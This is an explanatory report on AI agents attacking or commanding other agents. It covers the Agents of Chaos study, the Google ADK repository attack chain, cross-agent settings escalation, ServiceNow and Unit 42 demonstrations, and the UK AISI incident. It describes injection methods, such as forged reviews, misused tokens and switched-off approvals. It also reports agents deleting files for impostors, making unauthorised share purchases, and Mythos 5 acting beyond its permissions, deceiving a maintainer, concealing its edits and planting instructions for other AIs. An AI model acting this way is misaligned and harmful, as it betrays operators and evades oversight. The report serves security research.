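Laboratory tests usually give an agent one task and one kind of attack. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead ran six agents continuously in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks interacting with them and trying to break them. The agents had email accounts and lasting memory, and could use the chat service Discord and run commands on their own virtual machines. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Something went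 wrong in ten of the study's eleven main cases. In the eleventh, two agents solved a problem together. The study also reports five cases in which an attack failed or the agents behaved better than expected.

The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as the request was not obviously harmful. They listed and moved files, ran commands and disclosed email. One researcher said a deadline was close and asked an agent called Ash for a list of recent messages. Ash returned details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give a non-owner the social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it provided it with the number still included.

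Whether Ash accepted a false identity depended on the channel. One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the false name. It deleted its memory and configuration files and gave the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest recording the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. They add that this works only on platforms that provide such an ID.

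Two other agents, Doug and Mira, resisted a different impostor, who emailed them claiming to be their real owner and to have lost control of his accounts. They messaged the owner's Discord account to check and got a reply that nothing was wrong. They were right to reject the email, but a thief in control of the Discord account would have sent the same reply. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence, although both had relied on that one account.

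People made most of the requests, so the study provides less evidence about requests from AIs, but it includes some cases of agents influencing one another. A non-owner persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules stored in an online document, which the non-owner could keep editing. Following the edited rules, Ash sent another agent manipulative emails meant to make that agent shut down. Ash also shared the document with a third agent without being told to. Ash's owner had never approved the rules, and Ash did not check whether the person changing them had any authority over it.

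One agent's influence could also make another safer. The same researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, even though both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. When the agents later discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying. The researchers found no record of this new policy in Mira's long-term memory, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation. Mira might also have followed bad advice from another agent just as readily.

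One clear example in an exploratory study is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The study can't show how common the failure is, because the participants chose their own attacks, changed them when they failed and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. They also didn't send the same request once as a person and once as an AI, so the study doesn't show which sender the agents would obey more readily.

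The setup was also unusually permissive. The agents had unrestricted command-line access, and they served several users, contrary to the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software that ran them. A careful company would avoid some of these mistakes. But agents that work for a whole team have to deal with several people and other agents, and the results show that software designed for one owner can handle this badly.

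### Which instructions should a model follow?

Developers try to prevent such failures by training models to prioritise some instructions over others. OpenAI calls its version the chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions can come from OpenAI, from the developer who builds a product or from the user, and each instruction has an authority level. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

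Researchers call this kind of ordering an instruction hierarchy. The version in *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) has three levels. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, come first, followed by the user's instructions, then everything from tools, documents and chat history. If the system prompt and the user specify different output formats, the model should follow the system prompt. It may use information from a tool only if that information doesn't conflict with the two higher levels.

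A message from another AI has no obvious place in this scheme. If it arrives as the result of a tool call, it has the lowest authority. But if the software puts the same message in the position normally reserved for the user, as it might when one agent assigns another a task, the message has the user's authority. Programmers may choose that position for convenience, without deciding how much to trust the sending agent.

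Three levels may also be too few. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege by how much the system or its designer trusts the source, and allows any number of levels. A company could then rank a maintenance agent above a drafting agent. But a ranking only determines which instruction wins a conflict, not whether the maintenance agent may request a payment, which depends on the action as well as the sender.

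A ranking also helps little when instructions don't clearly conflict. In the malware tests, the system prompt included an instruction to work securely but no list of forbidden actions, so the model could detect a conflict only if it recognized that the command was insecure. If another agent presents a harmful change as routine maintenance, a model may rank every instruction correctly and still make the change.

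The model must also work out which parts of a message are instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that this depends on context. The same tool reply can be plain information in one conversation and, in another, imply that the model should share confidential project details. A filter that checked only the reply could not tell these cases apart.

Models may not follow a published rule. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Even a model that ranked every instruction perfectly would need to know who had sent each one. Ash was supposed to give its owner priority, but in the private channel it mistook someone else for its owner and gave that person priority instead.

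### Do the results apply to newer models?

Developers have since replaced the models in all these experiments, so none of the percentages should be read as a failure rate for current systems. The malware tests used models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and the persuasion tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. The clearest conformity results come from models that were small even for their time. The live agents ran on the most recent models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

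Better models probably refuse more often, as the flagship models did in Mellafe Zuvic's comparison. But those models were reading planted text, and in the malware study, a model's resistance to a document was a poor guide to its resistance to another agent. Llama 3.3 never ran the malware after reading a document, but ran it in five of six tests when another agent passed it on. A new model that ignores planted text still needs a separate test with requests from other agents.

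Some of the failures would remain even if the model improved. A more capable model might have been more suspicious of the false owner in the new private channel, but to be certain who was writing, it would still have needed the real owner's user ID to compare with the sender's.

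## What went wrong between the AI agents in Google's code repository?

A system can correctly identify the account that sent a request and still be wrong about who wants the work done, because an AI agent may be using the account. The code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit for building AI agents, had this weakness in mid-2026. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how a stranger could have used an agent open to the public to start another agent that only trusted project members were supposed to control. Lisichkin's employer, the security company Pillar Security, reported the problem to Google in June and disclosed it on 3 August, after Google had made repairs.

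### Two agents and one trusted account

The repository is on GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. Anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an issue, or propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. The change takes effect only when one of the project's maintainers merges it. GitHub can also run automated jobs, called workflows, in response to events in a repository, such as a new pull request or comment. Google's team used workflows to run its AI agents.

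A triage agent sorted incoming pull requests. Anyone could reach it by opening a pull request, because it started automatically and read what they had written. It had only three tools, which let it read, label and comment on a pull request.

Maintainers could call a more privileged agent by addressing a comment to it. Depending on the comment, the agent either reviewed the pull request or followed the maintainer's instruction. Its workflow gave it a token, a digital key that let it alter issues and pull requests but not the code. Before starting the agent, the workflow checked that the comment came from an account with a recognized role in the project, such as member or collaborator.

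The triage agent posted its comments from such an account, "adk-bot", which looked like a bot but was an ordinary user account with collaborator status. The agent logged in with a personal access token, a long-lived key that lets software act as a particular user. If a stranger used a pull request to get the triage agent to address a comment to the privileged agent, that comment would pass the check.

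Using a personal access token also removed a barrier between the two agents. GitHub gives each workflow its own temporary token, and according to GitHub's documentation, actions taken with that token generally don't start another workflow. The rule is meant to prevent accidental loops, but it would also have stopped one agent's actions from starting the other. It doesn't cover personal access tokens, which GitHub suggests to developers who want one workflow to start another.

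The workflow correctly identified adk-bot as the comment's author, but mistakenly treated the account's collaborator status as proof that a maintainer wanted the work done. That inference was reasonable only while every collaborator was a person. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem. The triage agent was acting on a stranger's text with a collaborator's authority, and nothing in its comments showed whether the stranger or a collaborator had prompted them. In effect, the triage agent therefore had the privileged agent's permissions as well as its own three tools.

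### Tampering with the review record

Lisichkin tested the idea in a replica, using a separate project and a personal access token for one of Lisichkin's own accounts. At first the triage agent ignored the planted requests because it was following instructions to apply the project's contributor guidelines. It complied when a request looked like a normal step in applying them, and its comment then started the privileged agent.

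Google's team had connected the privileged agent to a limited set of GitHub functions, but a missing setting let it run other commands, which it could use to get its workflow's token. An attacker with the token could use GitHub functions that the team had never meant the agent to have.

The token could not change code, but it could change the discussion around it. GitHub's permission to write to issues allows editing and deleting what other people have written, as well as posting comments. The permission to write to pull requests covers submitting and dismissing reviews, and a repository setting allowed automated jobs to approve changes. An attacker could therefore have made it look as if a maintainer had requested an automated review of a malicious change and the change had passed.

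Lisichkin staged this in the replica, using one account for the person who sorts pull requests and another for the maintainer. The tampering changed a request for the maintainer's review into a record of a completed, favourable review. A maintainer would still have had to merge the change.

### A later automation with wider credentials

Over the weekend after Lisichkin found the first weakness, Google's team added two more agents, built with the company's Antigravity software. An analysis agent read new issues and pull requests from outsiders and commented on some of them. When a trusted account asked for a fix, a code-fixing agent wrote one and opened a pull request. The analysis agent also posted as adk-bot, a trusted account, so it could ask for fixes even though the team had reserved those requests for trusted people.

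The same mistake put more at risk in the code-fixing agent's workflow, which held adk-bot's personal access token, a key for Google's programming services and a key to a Google Cloud account. The team had tried to restrict the agent to GitHub and version-control commands, but Lisichkin found that the restriction did not work. Even the permitted commands ran with adk-bot's token, so an attacker could have acted as adk-bot using only those commands.

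Outsiders could not tell how much access these credentials gave. The workflow's settings included permission to change the repository's contents, but that permission applied only to GitHub's temporary token, and this job used adk-bot's token instead. Lisichkin could not determine from public information whether adk-bot's token allowed direct changes to the main version of the code, although the disclosure's timeline calls the token "broadly scoped". Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI models, within a project dedicated to managing GitHub.

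### What the live repository showed

Lisichkin connected all the steps of the review tampering only in the replica, but evidence from the live repository makes it likely that the whole chain would have worked there too. Another researcher had already made the real triage agent post a harmless marker, which showed that text in a pull request could control what the agent wrote. The agent's comments displayed adk-bot's collaborator status. The privileged agent had also approved changes in a real pull request after a real collaborator asked it for a review.

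Lisichkin sent Google a video of an attack on the later automation, in which text in an issue led to the theft of the account's token. Lisichkin did not say whether the video was recorded in a replica. Lisichkin also sent a log of other people's attempts to inject instructions into agents in the live repository, but does not report that anyone used either attack chain to cause harm.

*AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, nevertheless classifies the case as an "incident" and not a "hazard". Its AI-generated explanation is that the attack paths demonstrated actual harm. "Hazard" would fit the public facts better, because a successful demonstration in a test project is evidence of what could have happened.

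### Google's response

The two reports overlapped but moved through Google's review separately.

| Date in 2026 | Finding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Review tampering | Lisichkin reported it to Google |
| 3 June | Review tampering | Lisichkin sent a video and an attack scenario, and Google accepted the report |
| 5 June | Wider credentials | Lisichkin reported it, and Google accepted the report the same day |
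| 8 June | Wider credentials | Lisichkin sent the full scenario, a video and the log of other people's attempts |
| 2 July | Wider credentials | Lisichkin confirmed that Google had removed the affected workflows |
| 9 July | Review tampering | Google said it had hardened the repository and declined to pay a reward |
| 16 July | Wider credentials | Google judged the impact to be reduced and confirmed some of what the cloud key could reach |
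| 21 July | Wider credentials | Google confirmed the fix |
| 3 August | Both | Pillar published the case, with the reward decision on the wider credentials still pending |

Google's reward panel decided that the review tampering did not qualify for payment, because a maintainer still had to merge the malicious change. The panel does not pay for supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants malicious code in software that other people then install, if they depend on deceiving a person. It did credit Lisichkin on its honourable mentions page.

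Some press coverage combined the two findings. dev.ua's *Google tools detect first-ever attack by one AI agent on another*, which relays a story from The Register, describes a privileged bot with access to internal secrets. This description fits the later automation, but the article then gives Google's reason for not rewarding the earlier report.

### How serious was it?

Pillar presents the case as a path towards a supply-chain compromise. dev.ua reports that the kit has been downloaded over 90 million times, so malicious code in a release could have reached many developers. But Lisichkin acknowledges that the review tampering did not lead directly to a compromise, and credits Google's other safeguards with protecting the repository. Pillar and Google largely agree on the facts but differ over how much to rely on the person who merges the change.

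Google is right that this person was a real barrier. The attacker could not force a merge, and Lisichkin's scenario also required the attacker to build a reputation through genuine contributions first. However, maintainers rely partly on earlier comments and reviews to decide how closely to examine a change, and the attacker could have forged those, so the flaw weakened the safeguard that Google cited. We don't know by how much, because nobody tested whether a maintainer would have believed the forged record.

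The argument about merging is weaker for the later automation, since a thief can use a stolen key without merging anything. Google instead judged that impact to be reduced because code goes through a further internal import and review before it reaches Google's codebase. That step would not stop someone from using the cloud key, and it is unclear from the public account whether it would protect people who take code directly from the public repository.

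Two weeks later, Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* described another flaw, in the repository of Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. Text in a public issue could lead an automated workflow to expose cloud credentials, which an attacker could use to gain editing rights across a Google Cloud project. Google said the project was a sandbox used only for sorting issues. But the excessive permission came from setup instructions that Google had published for other developers, so other projects could have the same problem.

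That attack did not depend on one agent calling another, but Pillar established more about what the credentials involved could do than it had in the Agent Development Kit case. The damage from an attack depends mostly on the permissions the attacker can use at the end, so an attack through two agents is not necessarily worse than an attack through one.

### Was it the first case of its kind?

Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The agents and the faulty check were in production, but Lisichkin ran the complete review-tampering attack only in a replica. There may also be earlier cases that were never made public, since a company that found a similar flaw in its own systems might have fixed it quietly.

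Strike Graph's *AI Agent Hacks Another AI Agent Inside Google*, a podcast with Lisichkin, is wrong in its broader claim that nobody had formally described one agent triggering another. In 2025, Lupinacci and colleagues had already tested whether one agent would run malware on another's instructions. Pillar added evidence that a large company had deployed agents in a way that let one trigger another.

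A person wrote the text that misled the triage agent, so the case provides little evidence about whether an AI would choose to exploit the path. An untrusted AI in the triage agent's position could have exploited it without any planted text.

### Which change would have broken the chain?

A separate identity for the triage agent would have stopped the attack earliest. If the agent had posted from an account without collaborator status, the privileged workflow would have ignored its comments. Unnamed experts quoted by dev.ua think this change alone would have prevented most of the attack. The new account would also have to stay off the list of trusted accounts. Developers can give software its own identity as a GitHub app, but an app's token can start other workflows, just as a personal access token can.

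The code-fixing agent would have needed more than this, because it read the whole issue, including comments that anyone could write. A stranger could have planted instructions in a comment and waited for a real maintainer to request a fix. The request would have been genuine, but the agent might still have followed the stranger's instructions.

Tokens with fewer permissions would have left the attack path open but reduced what an attacker could gain from it. Google's team could have prevented the forged approvals by changing the setting that let automated jobs approve pull requests. Forged comments are harder to prevent this way, because GitHub's permission for posting comments also allows editing other people's comments. The team could instead have kept the token out of the agent's reach and had a simple program post the agent's replies.

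GitHub's temporary token would have been safer for the code-fixing agent than adk-bot's long-lived one, but less convenient. With the temporary token, automatic tests and other workflows that check a new pull request would have waited for a person's approval before running on the agent's changes. GitHub mentions avoiding that wait as a benefit of the other kinds of token, which helps explain why a team might choose a riskier one.

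The team could also have required an approval that no agent can produce. A comment is a poor approval because any agent allowed to comment can write one. Lisichkin recommends placing a control between agents, one that injected text cannot forge, such as a confirmation that requires a maintainer's own login. Lisichkin also recommends keeping human review before a merge. The reviewer would have to look at the code itself, since agents can produce the labels and comments around it. Google's human check at the merge protected the code, but by then the code-fixing agent had already run with its keys. To protect the keys as well, the team would have had to require approval before that agent started.

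## Where else has one AI agent been shown to command another?

The agents in Google's repository affected each other through comments. Since 2025, researchers have shown similar failures through settings files, support tickets, conversations between agents and connections inside a single computer. All of these cases were tests, and in some, ordinary software received the commands, with no language model deciding whether to comply.

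### Settings files on a shared machine

Many coding agents ask for the user's approval before certain actions, and a settings file on the user's computer controls when they ask. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that planted text could make one such agent, GitHub Copilot, edit its own settings so that it stopped asking. Willison (2025) says in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that sensible agents have since blocked changes to their own settings.

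In September 2025, Rehberger showed that this protection fails when two agents, such as Copilot and Claude Code, run on the same machine. Planted text can lead the first agent to loosen the second agent's settings. The second agent then needs fewer approvals and can loosen the first agent's settings in return. Rehberger said this was possible with the tools and default settings of the time, and that few vendors had dealt with it well.

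The second agent treated its settings file as a record of what the user wanted. But an ordinary file is no proof of who last changed it, and an agent that runs under the user's account can usually change whatever the user can. The first agent also didn't have to persuade the second, because the software around a model reads the settings and the model never received a request it could refuse.

Stopping each of the *n* agents on a machine from changing its own settings closes *n* routes but leaves *n*(*n* − 1) by which one agent could change another's. Two agents have two such routes between them, and five have twenty. Each developer could forbid its agent to touch the other agents' files, but the list of forbidden files would need updating whenever a new agent came out. Hardy rejected a ban on individual sensitive files for the same reason.

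A stronger fix is to store the settings where no agent can write, or to run each agent in a container, an environment that gives it access only to chosen files. Willison's own conclusion was to use containers. Each agent would need a separate one, since two agents in the same container could still edit each other's settings. In his account, Willison describes no real intrusion and no vendor's fix for the two-agent version.

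### A support ticket that recruits a stronger agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as reports of a broken laptop. On its Now Assist platform, a feature called agent discovery lets an agent that can't finish a task alone get help from other agents on its team. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that a user with very few permissions could exploit this feature by writing a ticket. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November.

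In Costello's test, a user could create tickets but could not read other people's. The user planted instructions in a ticket, and an administrator then used an agent that reads and summarizes tickets. That agent could not change records, so the platform brought in a second agent that could. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the testing.

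The platform's access rules stopped the user from opening the confidential ticket directly. The agents could still open it because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the conversation, in this case the administrator. The agents treated the text in the ticket as part of the administrator's task.

Running an agent with its user's permissions is often a good rule. It would stop the employee in the earlier example from seeing everyone's salary. But in Costello's test, the rule helped the attacker, because the agent's user had far more access than the ticket's author. To catch the attack, the platform would also have had to consider what the author was allowed to see.

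ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello also described this to The Hacker News as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Customers can protect themselves by requiring a person to approve each privileged action, since the attacks worked only when the agents' tools ran without approval. They can also put agents that read outsiders' text in a different team from agents that change records.

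This leaves the work to customers, many of whom may not know there is anything to change. The models available for Now Assist supported agent discovery from the start. By default, the platform also put agents that served the same chat channel on the same team and let them find each other. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem and so has a reason to emphasize it, but ServiceNow confirmed how the feature behaves. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents on an MIT website, lists the case as risk research, not as an incident.

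### A conversation with a malicious partner

In the Google and ServiceNow cases, the attacker wrote text and waited for an agent to read it. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker that was itself an AI agent and could respond to its target's replies.

Unit 42's 2025 work used the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that lets agents from different companies find one another and pass on tasks. The protocol lets two agents exchange many messages and remember the earlier ones. The team built a financial assistant that served a user and a malicious research assistant that supplied it with market news. The financial assistant started each exchange by asking for news, so the agent that received the task was attacking the agent that had delegated it.

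In the first demonstration, the research assistant responded to the request for news with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually revealing its instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. Its log contains 17 entries between the request and the final answer. The researchers saw these entries on a developer's display, but an ordinary user would probably have seen only the news summary.

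In the second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's consent, then delivered the news as expected. This attack required knowing which tools the financial assistant had. Unit 42 notes that an attacker could learn this from public information or from the conversation in the first attack.

A partner in a long conversation can also drop a request that meets resistance and try another, or ask several innocent questions before a harmful one. This fits Buyl and colleagues' finding that friendly conversation makes models easier to persuade. But Unit 42's two demonstrations don't include a success rate, so they can't show how much the extra messages helped.

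Unit 42 says that the attack does not reveal a flaw in the Agent2Agent protocol and would affect any system in which agents trust their partners and remember the conversation. That seems fair, because a protocol can establish which agent is on the other end, and the research assistant really was the agent that the financial assistant had contacted. The financial assistant's mistake was to treat everything its partner asked for as part of the task, even though a request for news gave the research assistant no authority over the user's shares.

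Unit 42 also says that the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents. This is reasonable if the danger is a malicious agent from another company, but it is little reassurance to an operator who suspects one of its own agents, because the other agents already trust the untrusted AI by default.

Unit 42 built both agents for the demonstration, so no vendor had a product to fix. The team had not seen the attack used in the wild. Its main recommendation is to have a person confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence, such as a notification on the user's phone.

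### A local service that trusted its own machine

AutoGen Studio is a Microsoft tool for building and trying out teams of AI agents on a developer's computer. Microsoft (2026) disclosed in June that an agent's web browser could misuse a service in a development version of the tool. The service started other programs on the computer for agents to use as tools. It communicated through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data.

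Three checks were missing or too weak:

- **Origin:** the service accepted connections that appeared to come from the same computer. This kept out a malicious website open in the developer's own browser, but not a page that an agent had loaded in a browser of its own.
- **Login:** AutoGen Studio's login check skipped this service, because the designers expected the service to do its own checking. It never did, so turning on a login for the rest of the application made no difference.
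- **Choice of program:** the service started whatever program the request named, without comparing it to a list of approved tools.

If an agent on the same machine opened a malicious page, the page could start a program with the developer's permissions. Microsoft showed this in a controlled test that opened the computer's calculator, but a real attacker could have started a more harmful program.

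The agent did less in this attack than in the others. It only had to open the page, as it might if a user asked for a summary, and code in the page carried out the rest of the attack. The receiver was an ordinary program, so the attack used an agent against a tool and does not show one model commanding another. It still matters for the threat model because an untrusted AI that could make connections from the same computer would not have needed a malicious page, since the service would have treated the AI as local too.

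The maintainers made the service go through the normal login process and stopped it from taking the name of the program from the connection request. AutoGen Studio now stores those details in advance under an identifier, and the service refuses any connection with an identifier it doesn't recognize.

Few people were exposed, because the flaw affected only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its latest source code before the fix. Microsoft found that the version most users install had never included the service. It had also described the software as a prototype to be run in an isolated environment. But other developer tools also treat a connection from the same computer as safe, and Microsoft warns that this assumption fails once an agent on that computer can browse the web.

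### Trust between tools and agents

*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (roughly, "AI agents have learned to infect one another with commands through MCP trust links"; Antipov, 2026) reports broader findings by the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. In the chains Antipov describes, a planted instruction enters one component and reaches the next as an ordinary work request. The second component may check it less strictly than outside input because it comes from a trusted internal source.

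The first-hand record, Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), supports a narrower finding. It credits Mohiuddin with discovering a flaw in a Google program that connects agents to tools and data. The program followed web redirects without checking where they led, so an attacker or a malicious prompt could make it send requests to a company's internal systems. Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 for severity, and the record, dated 31 July, reports no exploitation. Antipov says Google fixed it in version 1.5.0.

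The program was a confused deputy, but the flaw does not show one agent commanding another, so it is weak evidence for the longer chains. Antipov says Mohiuddin calls these chains "protocol pivoting". *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines the term as entering through one communication standard and exploiting the trust between standards to reach abilities available only through another. For example, an attacker might start with a tool connected through MCP and end up giving tasks to agents through Agent2Agent. The paper argues that this is possible because the designers of each standard assumed it would operate alone.

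In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft apparently by the same researcher, Syed (2026) says that the MCP specification sets no binding security requirements. So the people who build each tool server have to decide for themselves what to check, and security may differ between the servers an agent connects to.

### What the cases have in common

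The table compares the four cases with the one in Google's repository. It leaves out the MCP Toolbox flaw, which involved only a tool server.

| Case | Interface | What the receiver accepted without proof | What the test gained | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Development Kit, 2026 | Comments | A comment from a collaborator's account came from a maintainer | A forged review record, in a replica | Hardened the repository and removed the later workflows |
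| Coding agents on one machine, 2025 | Settings file | The settings were the user's choice | An agent that no longer asked for approval | No fix reported by Willison |
| ServiceNow Now Assist, 2025 | Support ticket and agent discovery | Text in a ticket was part of the administrator's task | A confidential record and an administrator role | Documentation only |
| Financial and research assistants, 2025 | Conversation | A partner's extra requests belonged to the task | Private data and an unauthorized share purchase | Nothing, as the researchers built both agents |
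| AutoGen Studio, 2026 | Connection within one computer | A local connection was safe | A program run with the developer's permissions | Added a login check and changed how the service receives its instructions |

These attacks all started without a stolen password. In each one, the receiver relied on something that usually indicated permission, such as which account posted a comment or which computer opened a connection. Those signs were more reliable when only people and predictable programs could produce them.

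A more careful model would help in only some of these cases. The financial assistant and the privileged agents at Google and ServiceNow all read a request that they could in principle have refused. The second coding agent and the AutoGen Studio service had no chance to refuse, because ordinary software read the settings and started the program.

AppOmni and Unit 42 both recommend human approval as the main remedy, and it would probably have prevented the share purchase. In Rehberger's case, however, the attack switched the approvals off, which shows that an approval rule protects an operator only if the agents it restrains cannot change it.

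A person started every attack in the table. Even the malicious research assistant attacked because researchers had built it to. So the other cases, like the Google case, provide little evidence about whether an AI would try to command another agent unprompted.

These five cases are also a biased sample. Researchers can most easily examine open-source projects and products they can buy, and they seldom publish failed attacks. Several of the organizations that published these cases sell security products, which gives them a reason to look for alarming examples. We can't estimate what share of deployed agents have the weakness from five successes without a count of the failures.

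None of these cases was a real intrusion, which is only mildly reassuring because an investigator could easily mistake such an attack for normal work.

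## Have AI agents tried this without a human attacker?

At least one has. In July 2026, during a British government test of hacking skills, an AI agent left instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. Nobody had asked it to, and there is no public evidence that any of those systems obeyed. In other recent cases, agents have pressured, deceived or launched other agents to get round a restriction, apparently to finish a job that a person had given them.

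### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how well AI agents can hack by giving them simulated computer networks to attack. An agent succeeds if it retrieves a protected piece of data. In July 2026, AISI ran this exercise 122 times with seven models to compare an existing network with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people.

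Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine Mythos 5 runs were involved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

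AISI traces the 19 actions mainly to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5, so they don't give a precise estimate of how often the model would take such actions.

In the most serious run, the agent searched the internet for terms related to its task and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a code change containing malware, then used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When another user warned publicly that the change was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

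### Instructions planted for other AIs

The same agent also tried to put malicious instructions where it reasoned that AI coding assistants might read and follow them. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows two such attempts. One was a bug report with instructions for any AI agent that sorted the project's bug reports. The other was a message that seemed to come from a bot and was meant for the next AI agent that read it. It falsely claimed that the malicious change had already been approved.

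Both attempts fit the threat model closely. The agent could post comments but could not change the project's code, whereas an assistant working for a maintainer might have been able to. The false approval relied on the same weakness as the false approval in Google's repository, where a comment could pass for proof that a maintainer wanted something done. The idea of exploiting that weakness came from a security researcher in the Google case and from an AI agent in this one.

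AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful. That is weak evidence that coding assistants would resist, because the attempts would also have failed if no assistant read the text. A member of the public did run the malicious code, but they were suspicious of it and used an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access.

Instructions for other agents in the same test did work. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. This was closer to cooperation than to exploiting a confused deputy, because the later agents had the same task and permissions as the first and gained from the arrangement. It still let them do more, since they could act through accounts they had not created. An evaluator who examined each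 run separately could have missed where that access came from.

### The test conditions

AISI had made this behaviour easier. It wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. The agents could therefore reach real people without escaping from anything. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving anyone, and it says the need for such instructions had not been clear before.

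In some runs, AISI also gave the agent the wrong task instructions by mistake, which led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the exercise. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking limits. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

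Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI has since started adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, and the public cannot use these models with the filters off.

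### Did the agent believe its targets were real?

An agent that knows a person is real and carries on anyway is more worrying than one that mistakes the person for a character in an exercise. The agent's recorded reasoning in the UK test doesn't clearly fit either case. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

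Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tried to settle the question by experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task regularly summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack.

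With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would do real harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often recognized that it might be in a test of its conduct.

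Mythos 5 also argued badly that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human developers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on with its task.

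The reruns really were simulations, so a model that detected this might reasonably have continued because there was nobody to harm. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison for that reason.

Anthropic reached a similar view of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic said Claude attacked because it believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have based such strong claims on Claude's own statements, and it now blames biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

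Anthropic stresses that in those four incidents Claude never concealed evidence of its actions or tried to coordinate with other agents. AISI's incident included both concealment and attempted coordination.

### Agents that directed other agents

*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security company Irregular, describes a March 2026 experiment in which one agent pushed another into breaking a rule, with no planted text. Irregular built a network for a fictional firm and gave it AI agents for routine office work. A lead agent took questions from employees and passed requests to an analyst agent, which could run code, reach the internet and log in to the firm's internal wiki as an ordinary user.

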